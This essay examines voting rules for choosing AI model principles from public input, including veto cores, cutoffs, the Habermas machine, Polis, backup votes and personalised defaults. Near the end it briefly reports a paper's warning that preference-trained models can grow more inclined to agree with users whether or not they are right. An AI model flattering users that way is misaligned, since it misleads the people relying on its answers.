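To veto an option, the members of a group have to agree on what they would prefer to it. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) shows what would happen otherwise. Suppose two people rank three options in opposite orders. Each can veto their own last choice. Without the requirement to agree, they could also veto the middle option together, because each prefers something else to it, and no option would be left.

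### Why a fixed cutoff cannot do this

Dong and colleagues measure protection by veto power, the largest share of options that a group of a given size can exclude whatever everyone else says. Under a cutoff of α, a group of up to (1 − α)n people has no veto power, because a statement can pass without their support, but any larger group can block every statement. At a 50% cutoff, B and C cannot block any statement even if they act together. At 90%, C's 100 members can't block any either, but with one more member they could block all 33.

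This follows because cutoffs judge each statement independently, which is also what makes them attractive. Fixed cutoffs are the only rules that do this and also meet Dong and colleagues' three other conditions. If the result for a statement depends only on the votes it receives, and not on who cast them, it can depend only on the number of approvals. If extra approvals never hurt, there must be some number at which the statement starts to pass. And if equally valued statements get the same result, that number must be the same for all of them.

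A developer who wants to protect C therefore has to give up one of the four conditions. Independence is the natural one to drop, because only the objectors' votes on other statements show whether they are a cohesive group or scattered individuals. Without independence, however, participants can no longer tell whether a statement passed just by looking at its own vote count.

### Combining vetoes with approval

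A ranking doesn't show whether a person would accept the option they put last. Dong and colleagues warn that Moulin's original rule can therefore produce a very bad result. Suppose four people rank five options. Each person approves of three options and puts a different one of the first four last. All four disapprove of the fifth option and rank it second to last. Each person has one veto and uses it on their last choice, which removes the first four options even though three of the four people approve of each. The fifth option wins, although nobody approves of it.

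Dong and colleagues propose two rules that combine rankings with approvals. One of them, the disapproval veto core, keeps Moulin's inequality and adds that nobody can help block an option they approve. A group of s out of n people has veto power s/n. The added restriction doesn't solve the four-person problem, because each person objects to the option they veto, so the fifth option still survives.

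The approval-weighted veto core compares the group with the option's supporters instead of with all the voters. A group T that disapproves of an option can block it if

|T| ÷ (number of people who approve the option) > 1 − |S| ÷ m

An option with no approvals fails, so nothing passes in the four-person case. A group of s out of n voters has the least veto power when everyone outside it approves the option. Its veto power is then s/(n − s), which is barely more than s/n for a small group but reaches 100% for half the voters. A majority can therefore always block an option it disapproves of.

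| Group | Majority cutoff | Disapproval veto core | Approval-weighted veto core |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (100 people) | 0% | 10% | 11% |
| B (300 people) | 0% | 30% | 43% |
| A (600 people) | 100% | 60% | 100% |

Doubling everybody's veto would be a simpler way to let majorities block anything, but C could then block 20% of the options and B 60%. Doubling can also make an option pass because a new voter objects to it, since the newcomer makes the existing objectors a smaller share of the electorate. The approval-weighted rule avoids this because a new objector doesn't change the number of supporters.

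Either of the new rules lets a developer explain why a statement failed by pointing to the group that blocked it and to the alternatives that every member of that group preferred.

### What the three groups would end up with

To apply these rules to the ten-principle example, suppose that the members of each group rank the statements alike, with their own group's ten and the three shared ones at the top. The result then depends on whether B and C prefer each other's statements to A's. With no limit on the length of the list, these statements pass:

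| What B and C prefer | Majority cutoff | Disapproval veto core | Approval-weighted veto core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each other's statements to A's | 3 shared, 10 of A's | 3 shared, 1 of B's or C's | 3 shared |
| A's statements to each other's | 3 shared, 10 of A's | 3 shared, 10 of A's | 3 shared, 4 of A's |

In the first row, B and C can act as one group of 400. They can block a statement if there are 20 others that they all prefer. They all prefer 23 statements to any of A's, so they block all ten of A's. A blocks 19 of the other 20 statements. The last one passes the disapproval veto core with at most 300 approvals out of 1,000, which is a serious weakness if the statement will bind everybody. The approval-weighted rule lets A's majority block it.

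In the second row, B and C waste their vetoes on each other's statements, which A would have blocked anyway. The approval-weighted rule still gives B some protection. A's statements have only 600 supporters, so B's 300 members count as half and can block the six they like least.

The approval-weighted rule never selects one of C's principles when A and B object, because the objectors are a majority. In this example, the disapproval veto core selects one only if the one statement A doesn't block is C's. Otherwise, either rule can help C only by keeping other groups' principles out.

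Dong and colleagues assume that people vote truthfully, but the table shows how groups can gain by lying. If B and C really prefer A's statements but pretend to prefer each other's, they move from the second row to the first, and the disapproval veto core then removes all ten of A's statements. C can also gain by acting alone. If its members pretend to like A's statements least, they block three of them, at the risk of letting in one of B's. *Computing the proportional veto core* shows that such lies need not be hard to find, at least for a voter who judges a result by the worst option that could win. Under a fixed cutoff, a single voter would gain nothing by lying in this way.

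### How often a majority cutoff overrides a minority

To see whether the problem arises in practice, Dong and colleagues tested the rules on several datasets, including OpenAI's CoVal, in which participants ranked four answers to each prompt. Participants could also flag answers as unacceptable, and the researchers treated unflagged answers as approved. They excluded prompts where nobody flagged an answer, which left 319 cases.

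| Rule | Accepted an answer that a minority should have been able to block | Accepted an answer with under half approval |
|---|---|---|
| Majority cutoff | 50 cases | 0 |
| Disapproval veto core | 0 | 52 cases |
| Approval-weighted veto core | 0 | 0 |

The zeros follow from the definitions of the rules, so the 50 cases are more informative. With only four answers, a group needs more than a quarter of the participants to block even the answer it ranks last. So in each of these cases, over a quarter of the people had flagged the same answer as unacceptable and ranked it below the other three, and the majority cutoff still accepted it. About 17 people saw each CoVal prompt, so more than a quarter usually means at least five people.

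A group of 10% could not have blocked anything in this test, so the results don't show how often the cutoff overrides minorities as small as C. The 319 cases exclude the prompts without any flags, so 50 out of 319 overstates how often the problem arises across the whole dataset.

The approval-weighted rule protected minorities while accepting roughly as many answers as the majority cutoff did. In a typical case, the least popular answer it accepted had 80% approval, compared with 69% under the cutoff.

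With more options, smaller groups get a veto. Dong and colleagues also simulated 60 votes on allocating kidneys, using 301 people's stated priorities and 100 imaginary recipients per vote. A group of just over 1% of voters was enough to block its last choice. In 37 of the 60 votes, the majority cutoff accepted a recipient that some group should have been able to block. In nine survey datasets on political elections, the cutoff never accepted an option that a group should have been able to block. How often a cutoff overrides a minority evidently varies a great deal with the subject and the options.

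The researchers also argue that if everybody approves of an option, society should not accept one that some people reject. At least one answer had unanimous approval in 175 of the CoVal cases, but the approval-weighted rule also accepted other answers in 132 of them. The researchers therefore suggest adding a rule that removes those other answers. That makes sense when a chatbot needs only one good answer. For a specification it could do serious damage, because one platitude that everyone approved would remove every principle that even one person rejected.

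### Vetoes on a list of fixed length

If the list has only ten places, the vetoes must leave at least ten statements. Aziz and colleagues extend Moulin's rule to this case. When n people choose a list of k options from m, a group needs slightly more than n ÷ (m − k + 1) members for each veto. In the example this is 1,000 ÷ 24, or about 42 people, so C has two vetoes, B seven and A 14.

Suppose again that B and C prefer each other's statements to A's. Together they use their nine vetoes to strike out nine of A's ten statements. A uses its 14 vetoes on the other two groups' 20 statements, which leaves six. The only list that satisfies the rule has the three shared statements, one from A, which has 60% of the people, and six from B and C, which have the other 40%.

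This happens because B and C submitted 20 of the 30 contested statements and A ran out of vetoes. If A had submitted 20 and B and C ten between them, A could have blocked all ten. A group can therefore gain by submitting many variations on its own ideas, since its opponents need another veto to block each one. So it is essential to merge duplicates before the vote, and whoever merges them partly decides how much of what it opposes each group can block.

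Outsiders may also struggle to check the result. Aziz and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given list satisfies their condition is coNP-complete, so probably no method can check the list quickly for every large vote. Producing a list that satisfies the condition is much easier. A developer can apply one of the rules that always choose from Moulin's original core, put the winner on the list, remove it from the ballots and repeat until the list is full.

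### Finding one statement among unlimited possibilities

A language model can write any number of statements, so it matters even more which ones are counted. Chooi and colleagues study how to choose a single statement that represents common ground. Their main example is the Habermas machine, an AI mediator.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes how the machine works. Members of a small group, usually five people, each write a paragraph about a political question. One language model drafts group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings. The machine repeats this several times, and the members rank the resulting statements themselves. They then write criticisms of the winner, and the machine produces revised statements for another vote.

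The machine uses the Schulze method, a voting rule under which a statement wins if a majority prefers it to each of the others. Chooi and colleagues object that this lets even a slight majority override a minority, however much the minority dislikes the result. They propose choosing from the proportional veto core instead.

Tessler and colleagues chose the Schulze method, a voting rule under which near-identical statements don't split the vote. Chooi and colleagues show how this can harm a minority. Suppose the model drafts 99 neutral statements, which voters see as interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, it wins, because the Schulze method in effect treats the 99 neutral statements as a single rival. The veto core counts them separately, so any group with more than 1% of the voters can block the insult if all its members prefer the neutral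 statements.

Counting every statement separately protects the minority here, but in the ten-place example it let B and C use up A's vetoes. The results differ because the pools contain different statements. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that voters must find the source of the statements broadly acceptable. They suggest, among other options, picking people at random and having a model write a statement from each person's point of view, so that the pool reflects the population.

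In the example, about 60% of the statements would then come from A. Suppose no statements are shared, and B and C rank them all the same way, with A's at the bottom. A can block everything from B and C. With 40% of the voters, B and C can together block the 40% of the pool they like least, which is two thirds of A's statements. The winner is still one of A's statements, but from the third that B and C mind least. Under a majority vote, A would have no reason to avoid the other two thirds.

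### Striking out statements one at a time

Nobody can rank an unlimited number of statements, so Chooi and colleagues' algorithm samples a set of them from the model. It picks a person at random and removes the statement that person likes least, then repeats this with another person until one statement is left.

Members of a 10% minority make about a tenth of the removals. In the example with the insult, the first minority member picked removes it. The insult survives all 99 removals only if the algorithm never picks a minority member, which has a probability of 0.9⁹⁹, or about 3 in 100,000.

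The algorithm's guarantee is slightly weaker because it uses a sample. A group can be sure of blocking a statement only if it meets Moulin's condition by a margin, called ε. The number of statements and people needed grows roughly with 1/ε² but does not depend on the size of the population. For a margin of ten percentage points and 95% certainty, the formula in the proof gives about 10,800 statements. Nobody is likely to run the algorithm on that scale, because the first person would have to find the worst statement among them.

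Much smaller samples worked well in simulations. The researchers used GPT-5 mini to play 100 people with varied backgrounds, write 100 statements on each topic and rank them. They gave each voting rule only 20 of the people and 20 of the statements, then calculated the margin by which some group in the full population could have blocked the winner. A margin of zero means that no group could.

On abortion, the average margin was 0.08 percentage points for a veto rule similar to their algorithm and 1.1 points for the Schulze method. Choosing the statement with the most first-place votes gave 8.7 points, which was worse than picking a statement at random (6.1). The veto rule clearly did best, but the Schulze method's average failure was also small. These results give little reason to think that the Habermas machine regularly overrides minorities, although there could still be a few large failures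 behind an average of 1.1 points.

The same simulations also produced a more worrying result. The researchers gave a language model the 20 statements and asked it to write common ground on abortion. Its statement had an average margin of only 0.6 points in the mixed population but 23 points in an all-conservative one, again worse than picking at random (18). The veto rule's margin stayed close to zero. Telling the model about the voters' backgrounds instead of showing it their statements cut its margin to 11 points, still far above the veto rule's.

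The researchers suspect that models learn to suit the general population and therefore do worse with groups that differ from it. If so, a developer should not rely on a model to predict what a religious minority could accept. But a language model also simulated all the "voters" in this test, so the test shows only that the model's compromises failed to suit its own portrayal of conservatives, and real conservatives might have reacted differently.

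### What the Habermas machine did for minorities

Results from the Habermas machine partly answer the criticism. Across experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, Tessler and colleagues placed members' opinions and the group statements on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with the question, then estimated how much weight each statement gave to the minority side. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After members wrote criticisms, the weight rose to 0.36, more than the minority's proportional share.

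This suggests that the chance to object in writing helped minorities more than the vote did. Tessler and colleagues think the first statement tends to appeal to the majority, the minority then criticises it, and the revision moves towards the minority's view. Members also preferred the revised statements to the first ones, so the majority does not seem to have resented the change.

Chooi and colleagues reply that these weights are averages and guarantee nothing to any particular group. The experiments also used groups of five, where the minority is one or two people, so they cannot show how a view held by 5% of a large population would fare. Placing a statement on a single line between agreement and disagreement also cannot show whether it contains something the minority finds intolerable. A statement could lean towards the minority overall and still include a sentence that its members would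 have vetoed.

The discussions also changed people's opinions. The initial majority grew in 29–32% of rounds and the minority in 20–26%. Good arguments may have persuaded people in the minority, but a process that gives extra weight to minority views in the text can still end with fewer people holding them.

The machine's voting rule is easy to replace. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a later essay about the system, says that a different rule could deliberately amplify minority voices. It also says that designing the machine to represent people fairly is unlikely to "guarantee fairness in any formal sense". One reason is that the machine's votes are based on predictions of what people want, which the essay says may be less accurate for people who don't naturally write in standard English. A veto based on a wrong prediction would remove the wrong statement, and the person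 it was meant to protect might never find out.

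## How should a public-input process treat views below the cutoff?

Reserved places and vetoes change which statements win, but some statements lose under any rule. A developer still has to decide whether to publish those, put them to another vote, apply them only in certain situations or offer them as settings. How much of this it owes their supporters depends on how strong the case for a cutoff is.

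### The case for a cutoff

Defenders of cutoffs note that a default applies to everyone who doesn't change it. Dong and colleagues argue that society has no democratic grounds for accepting an option that lacks sufficient support. Huang and colleagues make the practical argument that groups who feel unheard are less likely to reject a document that rests on broad consensus. Gabriel points out that voting shows people have actively endorsed a principle, which can make it binding in a way that a good argument alone cannot.

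The possibility that most people are morally mistaken is a better reason to reopen decisions regularly than to lower the cutoff. The usual objection to relying on consensus is that it favours whatever people already accept. Gabriel warns that people in the past considered serious injustices acceptable, that we may be making similar mistakes, and that it would be wrong to tie AI too closely to present morality. A minority may notice an injustice first, and a high cutoff will keep its view out until most other people have changed their minds. But a lower cutoff would also let in minority views that are simply wrong, because votes don't show which views are right.

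A high cutoff also helps keep out contradictions. If everybody votes on every statement and the cutoff is 85%, at least 70% of participants must have approved both statements in any pair that passes (85 + 85 − 100). Few people approve two statements that flatly contradict each other, so such a pair is unlikely to pass. With a cutoff below 50%, two statements can pass with no supporters in common. In the ten-principle example, where group A has 600 members, B has 300 and C has 100, A's principle about liberty and B's principle about welfare both pass at a cutoff of 30%, though nobody supports both.

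Less direct conflicts can remain even with a high cutoff. Under Anthropic's public constitution, the judge should prefer the response that is "least dangerous or hateful", but also the one most likely to go along with questions "without filter".

Critics reply that leaving a dispute out does not settle it. The model still has to answer, so the choice passes to the developer, the AI judge or the people who rate answers. Huang and colleagues write that trade-offs between principles need "much more human input and care". A defender could answer that the public had its chance to agree, and that a company's staff can weigh evidence the voters never saw. That is reasonable if the company discloses what it decided. But the worry about contradictions is no reason to exclude a principle about explaining a small religion's customs in believers' own terms, which may miss the cutoff only because few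 people have thought about it.

Some rejected views would harm other people if a model acted on them. For example, one participant in Anthropic's vote wanted to stop people with a criminal record from using AI. But counting supporters is a poor test of harm. Gabriel describes rights as claims by individuals against collectives that "resist aggregation", so many votes are not enough to override them. A developer could check every statement against a published list of rights before the vote. This would remove a harmful proposal even if 90% of people supported it, and keep a harmless one with only 5% support. Human rights are a plausible starting point because, as Gabriel notes, African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions all offer justifications for them.

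But people also disagree about rights. Gabriel accepts that human rights mainly concern how states treat individuals, so it is unclear what they require of an AI. A parent who wants help explaining a traditional religious view of homosexuality might appeal to freedom of religion, while a gay teenager in the same family might appeal to protection from discrimination. A rights check would be just another internal review unless the procedure for drawing such boundaries were public and open to challenge. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026), which is mainly about AI that generates or judges images of public spaces, recommends such a procedure.

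Gabriel proposes handling disagreement through a fair procedure, which would ideally give no party an arbitrary advantage, produce detailed guidance, leave few gaps and include the reasoned opinions of everyone willing to cooperate. Anthropic's cutoff does badly on the first two criteria. Anthropic based it on the length of a document its staff had written, a group's protection depended on how the software clustered it, and some of the principles that passed gave hardly any guidance. I think a cutoff is defensible for rules that bind everyone, provided the developer sets it in advance and has some other use for the views that fall below it.

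### The critique of Polis

Some critics doubt that a high score on Polis, the software Anthropic used, amounts to consensus. Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, describes an older idea of consensus as something people create by discussing their differences. The developers of Polis instead treat it as a pattern that already exists in people's opinions and that an algorithm can find. Connor calls the results "illusions of consensus" because participants vote on isolated statements and never have to answer one another.

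A Dutch civic association gave up Polis after one trial, partly because its leader, Rogier de la Rive Box, saw no connection in content between the statements Polis presented as consensus, and partly because of concerns about data protection. He thinks people can reach consensus only by talking in person. This is one association's experience, and Connor found no other public criticism like it.

Colin Megill, a co-founder of Polis, defends its lack of replies as a way to include more people. On social media most people read and only a few write, so the discussion reflects those few. Clicking "agree" takes almost no effort, so everyone can take part. That could help members of a small group who would rather not defend their beliefs to strangers.

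Connor's most interesting evidence is an experiment that the developers of Polis published in 2023. Claude wrote statements intended to attract consensus, based on a 2018 conversation among residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky. One was "we all want a safe, supportive, and thriving community". The residents' own most popular statements were much more pointed. They agreed by 509 to 23 that officials connected to a project should abstain from voting on it, and by 143 to 4 that citizens needed more say in the city's development because too many developers were "calling the shots". Claude's statements left these conflicts out. The researchers could not test Claude's statements on residents, so we don't know whether people would have accepted them.

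The comparison partly supports Polis, since a Polis vote produced the pointed statements. However, the residents were mostly united against outsiders such as property developers and cable companies. When participants disagree with one another, neither side's statement can score well, and the statements that win are those both sides can accept. Anthropic's vote produced principles such as "most acceptable" and "most worthwhile" without a language model drafting any of them. Polis is therefore a reasonable way to find agreement, but a low score alone should not exclude a disputed value.

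### Publishing the statements that lost

The easiest improvement is to publish every losing statement with its support in each opinion group, how many people passed on it, how many never saw it, and why it failed. In the ten-principle example, the entry for one of C's statements would show 0% support in A, 0% in B and 100% in C. A reader could then tell that a cohesive group holds the view, which the overall figure of 10% does not show.

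*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* similarly proposes that developers report distributions of opinion and abstentions, and include minority reports where appropriate. It also proposes that they decide in advance what would make them revise a decision. For instance, a developer might promise to reopen a question if members of a religion keep reporting that the model misdescribes their customs.

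US government agencies already have to give reasons of this kind. *DOCKET* (2026) explains that when an agency proposes a regulation, anyone can comment, and the agency must by law answer the significant comments. A point raised by a single person can require an answer, because the process is not a vote. Anthropic and OpenAI have gone part of the way toward this by releasing their participants' votes and ratings.

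Answering comments takes staff time, and AI could produce many more of them. *DOCKET* tests how well language models write feedback on proposed regulations. The models did well on style and argument, and better-presented comments are more likely to get past an agency's filters. But the models expressed a narrow range of views, possibly because the formal language of rulemaking leads them to write like lawyers and agency staff. A developer that used a model to represent absent groups might therefore get many polished comments but few new ideas.

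Publishing views below the cutoff can expose a small group to unwanted attention. Reporting by opinion group instead of demographic group avoids some of this risk because opinion groups are based only on votes. But publishing a view does not change the model's behaviour, so it mainly helps people who want to argue their case again.

### Testing how easily the list changes

A developer can recalculate the results with slightly different cutoffs, different numbers of opinion groups and random subsets of participants, then report how often each statement passes. Huang and colleagues recommend such sensitivity tests for future work.

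Chance alone could have changed many of Anthropic's results. Suppose a statement had 90 votes from the larger opinion group and 49 from the smaller one, roughly the average for each. If 90% of each group truly agreed with it, it would have passed the cutoff of 0.723 about nine times in ten. With 85% agreement it would have passed slightly more than a third of the time, and with 80% about one time in 25. These estimates are rough, but a public-input process should probably treat statements with 80–90% support as undecided.

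The tests would help a group like C when its objection counts under one clustering but not under another. They take little work and need no new participants, but they can't help a view that fails under every reasonable setting, as C's own statements do. They also produce several defensible lists, and a company might pick the one it likes best. To prevent this, it should fix the main settings before the vote and use the tests only to decide which statements to review again.

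### A second round

In a second round, participants could see why a statement failed, reword it or merge it with another, and vote again. Good candidates for this round are statements with unstable results and statements that one group supports and another blocks. OpenAI acknowledges that the only way to find out whether people want a proposed change is to ask them directly about it and how it would affect the model's behaviour. Huang and colleagues also suggest letting participants deliberate and showing them examples of a model's answers.

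Suppose group A rejects group B's principle about collective welfare because A's members fear the model would override people's choices. B could reword the principle to say that the model should point out when a choice may harm others. A might accept this, and B would get part of what it wanted. The first vote could not have led to this compromise because it recorded A's objection but not the reason.

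The best evidence for second rounds comes from the Habermas machine, whose statements gave minorities more weight after participants had criticised the first version. Those participants were in groups of about five. In a process with 1,000 participants, a minority of 50 would have to get hundreds of strangers to read its objection, so the benefit could be smaller.

A second round also answers Connor's criticism better than the other options, because people respond to one another's reasons. It costs more, though, and some participants will not return. OpenAI's researchers brought back 685 of about 1,000 people for a follow-up study. At that rate, about 34 people from a group of 50 would return, and they would probably over-represent the most committed.

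A more serious danger is that people will reword a statement until nobody objects and it no longer means much. A developer can check for this by having an AI judge apply the old and new wordings to the same pairs of answers. If the new wording no longer favours the answers the group wanted, the group has gained very little by winning the vote.

### Backup votes

In an election, a backup vote lets people name another party in case their first choice misses the threshold. Peters and four colleagues compare three ways of counting such votes:

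- **Direct winners only:** every party with enough first choices gets in, and everyone else's vote moves to the party they rank highest among those.
- **Single transferable vote:** the party with the fewest votes drops out and its votes move to the next choice, until every remaining party has enough.
- **Greedy plurality:** officials consider parties in order of first choices and add each one if all the selected parties would still have enough supporters.

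The choice of method can change who is represented. In one of their examples, 15 people vote and a party needs five supporters. Six people put party Z first, four put W, three put X and two put Y. The nine who don't put Z first don't rank it at all. Under the first method, only Z gets in, so those nine have no representation. Under the second, Y drops out, then W, and the votes for both move to X, so Z and X get in and everyone is represented. Under the third, Z and W get in, and X's three supporters are left out.

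The researchers also asked people how they would rank the parties in France's 2024 European election, where 12% of votes went to lists below the 5% threshold. Their results suggest that all three methods would have wasted far fewer votes without filling the parliament with small parties. Between 5% and 29% of participants gave first place to a smaller party than the one they voted for, or planned to vote for, in the real election. The highest figures come from volunteers, who were younger, better educated and further left than the population.

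Public bodies have been reluctant to adopt backup votes. Between 2013 and 2015, lawmakers in three German states considered bills to introduce them but passed none. An official review in New Zealand heard strong support for the idea but recommended a lower threshold instead, to avoid making voting more complicated.

Backup votes would add little to a process like Anthropic's, where participants could already approve as many statements as they liked. They would be more useful in a second round that asked people to choose between rival wordings. Members of a small religion could rank "explain customs in believers' own terms" first and "give believers' reasons alongside historians' reasons" second. This would let them vote for what they most wanted without hurting the compromise's chances. Backup votes would not help a group that had no acceptable second choice.

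### Reserved places, vetoes and weights

Reserved places suit a cohesive group that wants the model to do something specific, but they can subject everyone to a principle that only that group supports. A veto suits a cohesive group that wants to keep something out, though it can remove a rule that most people find useful. Researchers have tried both methods mainly on existing votes and ratings.

A process could also drop the cutoff and use every statement in training, giving more weight to those with more support. Huang and colleagues mention this as an alternative to their method and suggest weighting by group-aware consensus. That weighting would not help any group in the ten-principle example, because all 30 of the groups' own statements score zero and the AI judge would use only the three shared ones.

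Weighting by overall support would give C some influence, but very little. The 33 statements have 13,000 approvals in total, so a judge that drew principles in proportion to approvals would use each of C's statements in one comparison out of 130. Suppose that only one of C's statements is relevant to a question, and that the judge picks an answer at random whenever it draws a different statement. If there are two answers, equally likely before training, and the training penalty is the weak one used in earlier examples, the trained model would give C's preferred answer about 54% of the time.

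If C instead had one reserved place on a list of ten, the judge would draw its principle in a tenth of comparisons, and the same calculation gives 88%. So a short list with reserved places is much better than a long list with weights at giving small groups a noticeable effect on the model. A developer could improve the weighted version by having the judge choose only among principles relevant to the question. The judge would then always use C's statement for the few questions that it alone addresses.

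### Conditional principles

People who disagree about a general principle may still agree about particular cases. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Caputo discusses, calls these "incompletely theorized agreements". Judges with different values can accept the same result and a narrow explanation for it while leaving the deeper question open. A developer could likewise ask participants about specific situations and write principles that state when they apply.

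OpenAI's prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in Senegal shows how a conditional principle might work. The principle could require the model to explain the religious background when a user asks why people accept the practice, and otherwise to keep to the economics. People who wanted Islamic context and people who wanted no unrequested religious commentary would both get much of what they asked for. OpenAI's Model Spec already has some conditional rules, such as the one on persuasive political content.

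Conditional principles work well for people who mainly want good answers to their own questions, but they do little for a group that thinks nobody should get help with a particular act. They also depend on the model detecting when a condition applies. For example, a rule that allows erotica only for adults requires a way to identify who is an adult.

Sunstein acknowledges that reasoning from cases requires some standard for deciding which similarities matter. If participants agree on how a model should discuss polygyny in Senegal, an AI judge would still have to decide whether the model should treat arranged marriage in India the same way. Conditional principles therefore narrow the judge's discretion without removing it.

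### Several defaults and personalisation

OpenAI already offers custom personalities and suggests that future work could define several defaults, each reflecting a different value system. Members of group B could then choose a default that puts more weight on collective welfare without having to outvote group A.

If users can choose between settings for a model, someone still has to decide which settings exist. If a developer offers four, a group with 5% of the population may not get one. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that methods for representing many perspectives still define which views count as acceptable. The paper also warns that models trained on people's preferences can become more inclined to agree with users, whether or not the users are right, and that personalised models may create echo chambers.

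*Demographic Pluralism* (2026) uses public demographic data to predict how groups within a population would answer opinion questions, then combines the predictions. The method outperformed an earlier one on four open-weight models and worked best when every group had equal weight. Equal weighting may help small groups, but someone has to define the groups first. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* notes that the choice of underlying model sometimes affects such predictions more than the demographic details do.

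Even an accurate estimate for a group is weak evidence about one person. A Muslim who asks about polygyny may strongly oppose it, and would have good reason to resent a model whose answers were based on the opposite assumption. Letting users choose a setting is better than guessing their values. But many people never change their settings, and OpenAI describes defaults as "powerful", so personalisation doesn't remove the need to choose the default fairly.

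### Which options suit which rules

| Option | Whom it helps most | Main drawback | Experience so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing losing statements | Groups that want to argue their case again | Takes staff time and leaves the model unchanged | Partial releases by Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Sensitivity tests | Groups near the cutoff or hidden by clustering | Cannot rescue a view that always fails | Tests on election surveys |
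| Second round | Groups whose aims others could accept in different words | Cost, people dropping out, diluted wording | Habermas machine, in small groups |
| Backup votes | Groups with an acceptable second choice | More complicated voting | French survey experiment |
| Reserved places | Cohesive groups that want the model to do something | Narrowly supported principles apply to everyone | Tests on existing votes and a small pilot |
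| Minority veto | Cohesive groups that want to keep something out | Can remove useful rules | Tests on existing ratings |
| Weighting in training | Larger minorities | Hardly any effect for small groups | Suggested in Anthropic's experiment |
| Conditional principles | People who want good answers to their own questions | The model has to recognise the condition | Some rules in OpenAI's Model Spec |
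| Several defaults | People whose values mainly affect themselves | Flattery, echo chambers, limited choice of settings | Custom personalities at OpenAI |

Publishing the losing statements and testing the list are worthwhile for every kind of rule, because they take relatively little effort and do not impose anyone's values on others.

Bans need the broadest support because users cannot switch them off. A high cutoff in every opinion group makes sense for bans, and so does a veto for any group whose way of life a ban would restrict. Bans that protect basic rights should come from a published rights check instead of the vote, because otherwise one group could veto another's protection.

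A default can have narrower support because users can ask for something else. Most defaults can still come from statements that nearly everyone accepts, with some places reserved for small groups' principles that don't contradict those statements. The principle about explaining a small religion's customs fits one of these places, since it affects few questions and puts little burden on other people. A second round, with backup votes between rival wordings, could help such groups find a version that others will accept.

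For contested topics, I would try conditional principles first, because they work even for people who never look at the settings. Offering several defaults also helps when the answer mainly affects the person asking, but it is a poor fit for something like targeted political persuasion, which affects people who never chose the setting. In such cases the developer has to make one decision for everyone, and it should publish its reasons and the number of people in each group who wanted something else.
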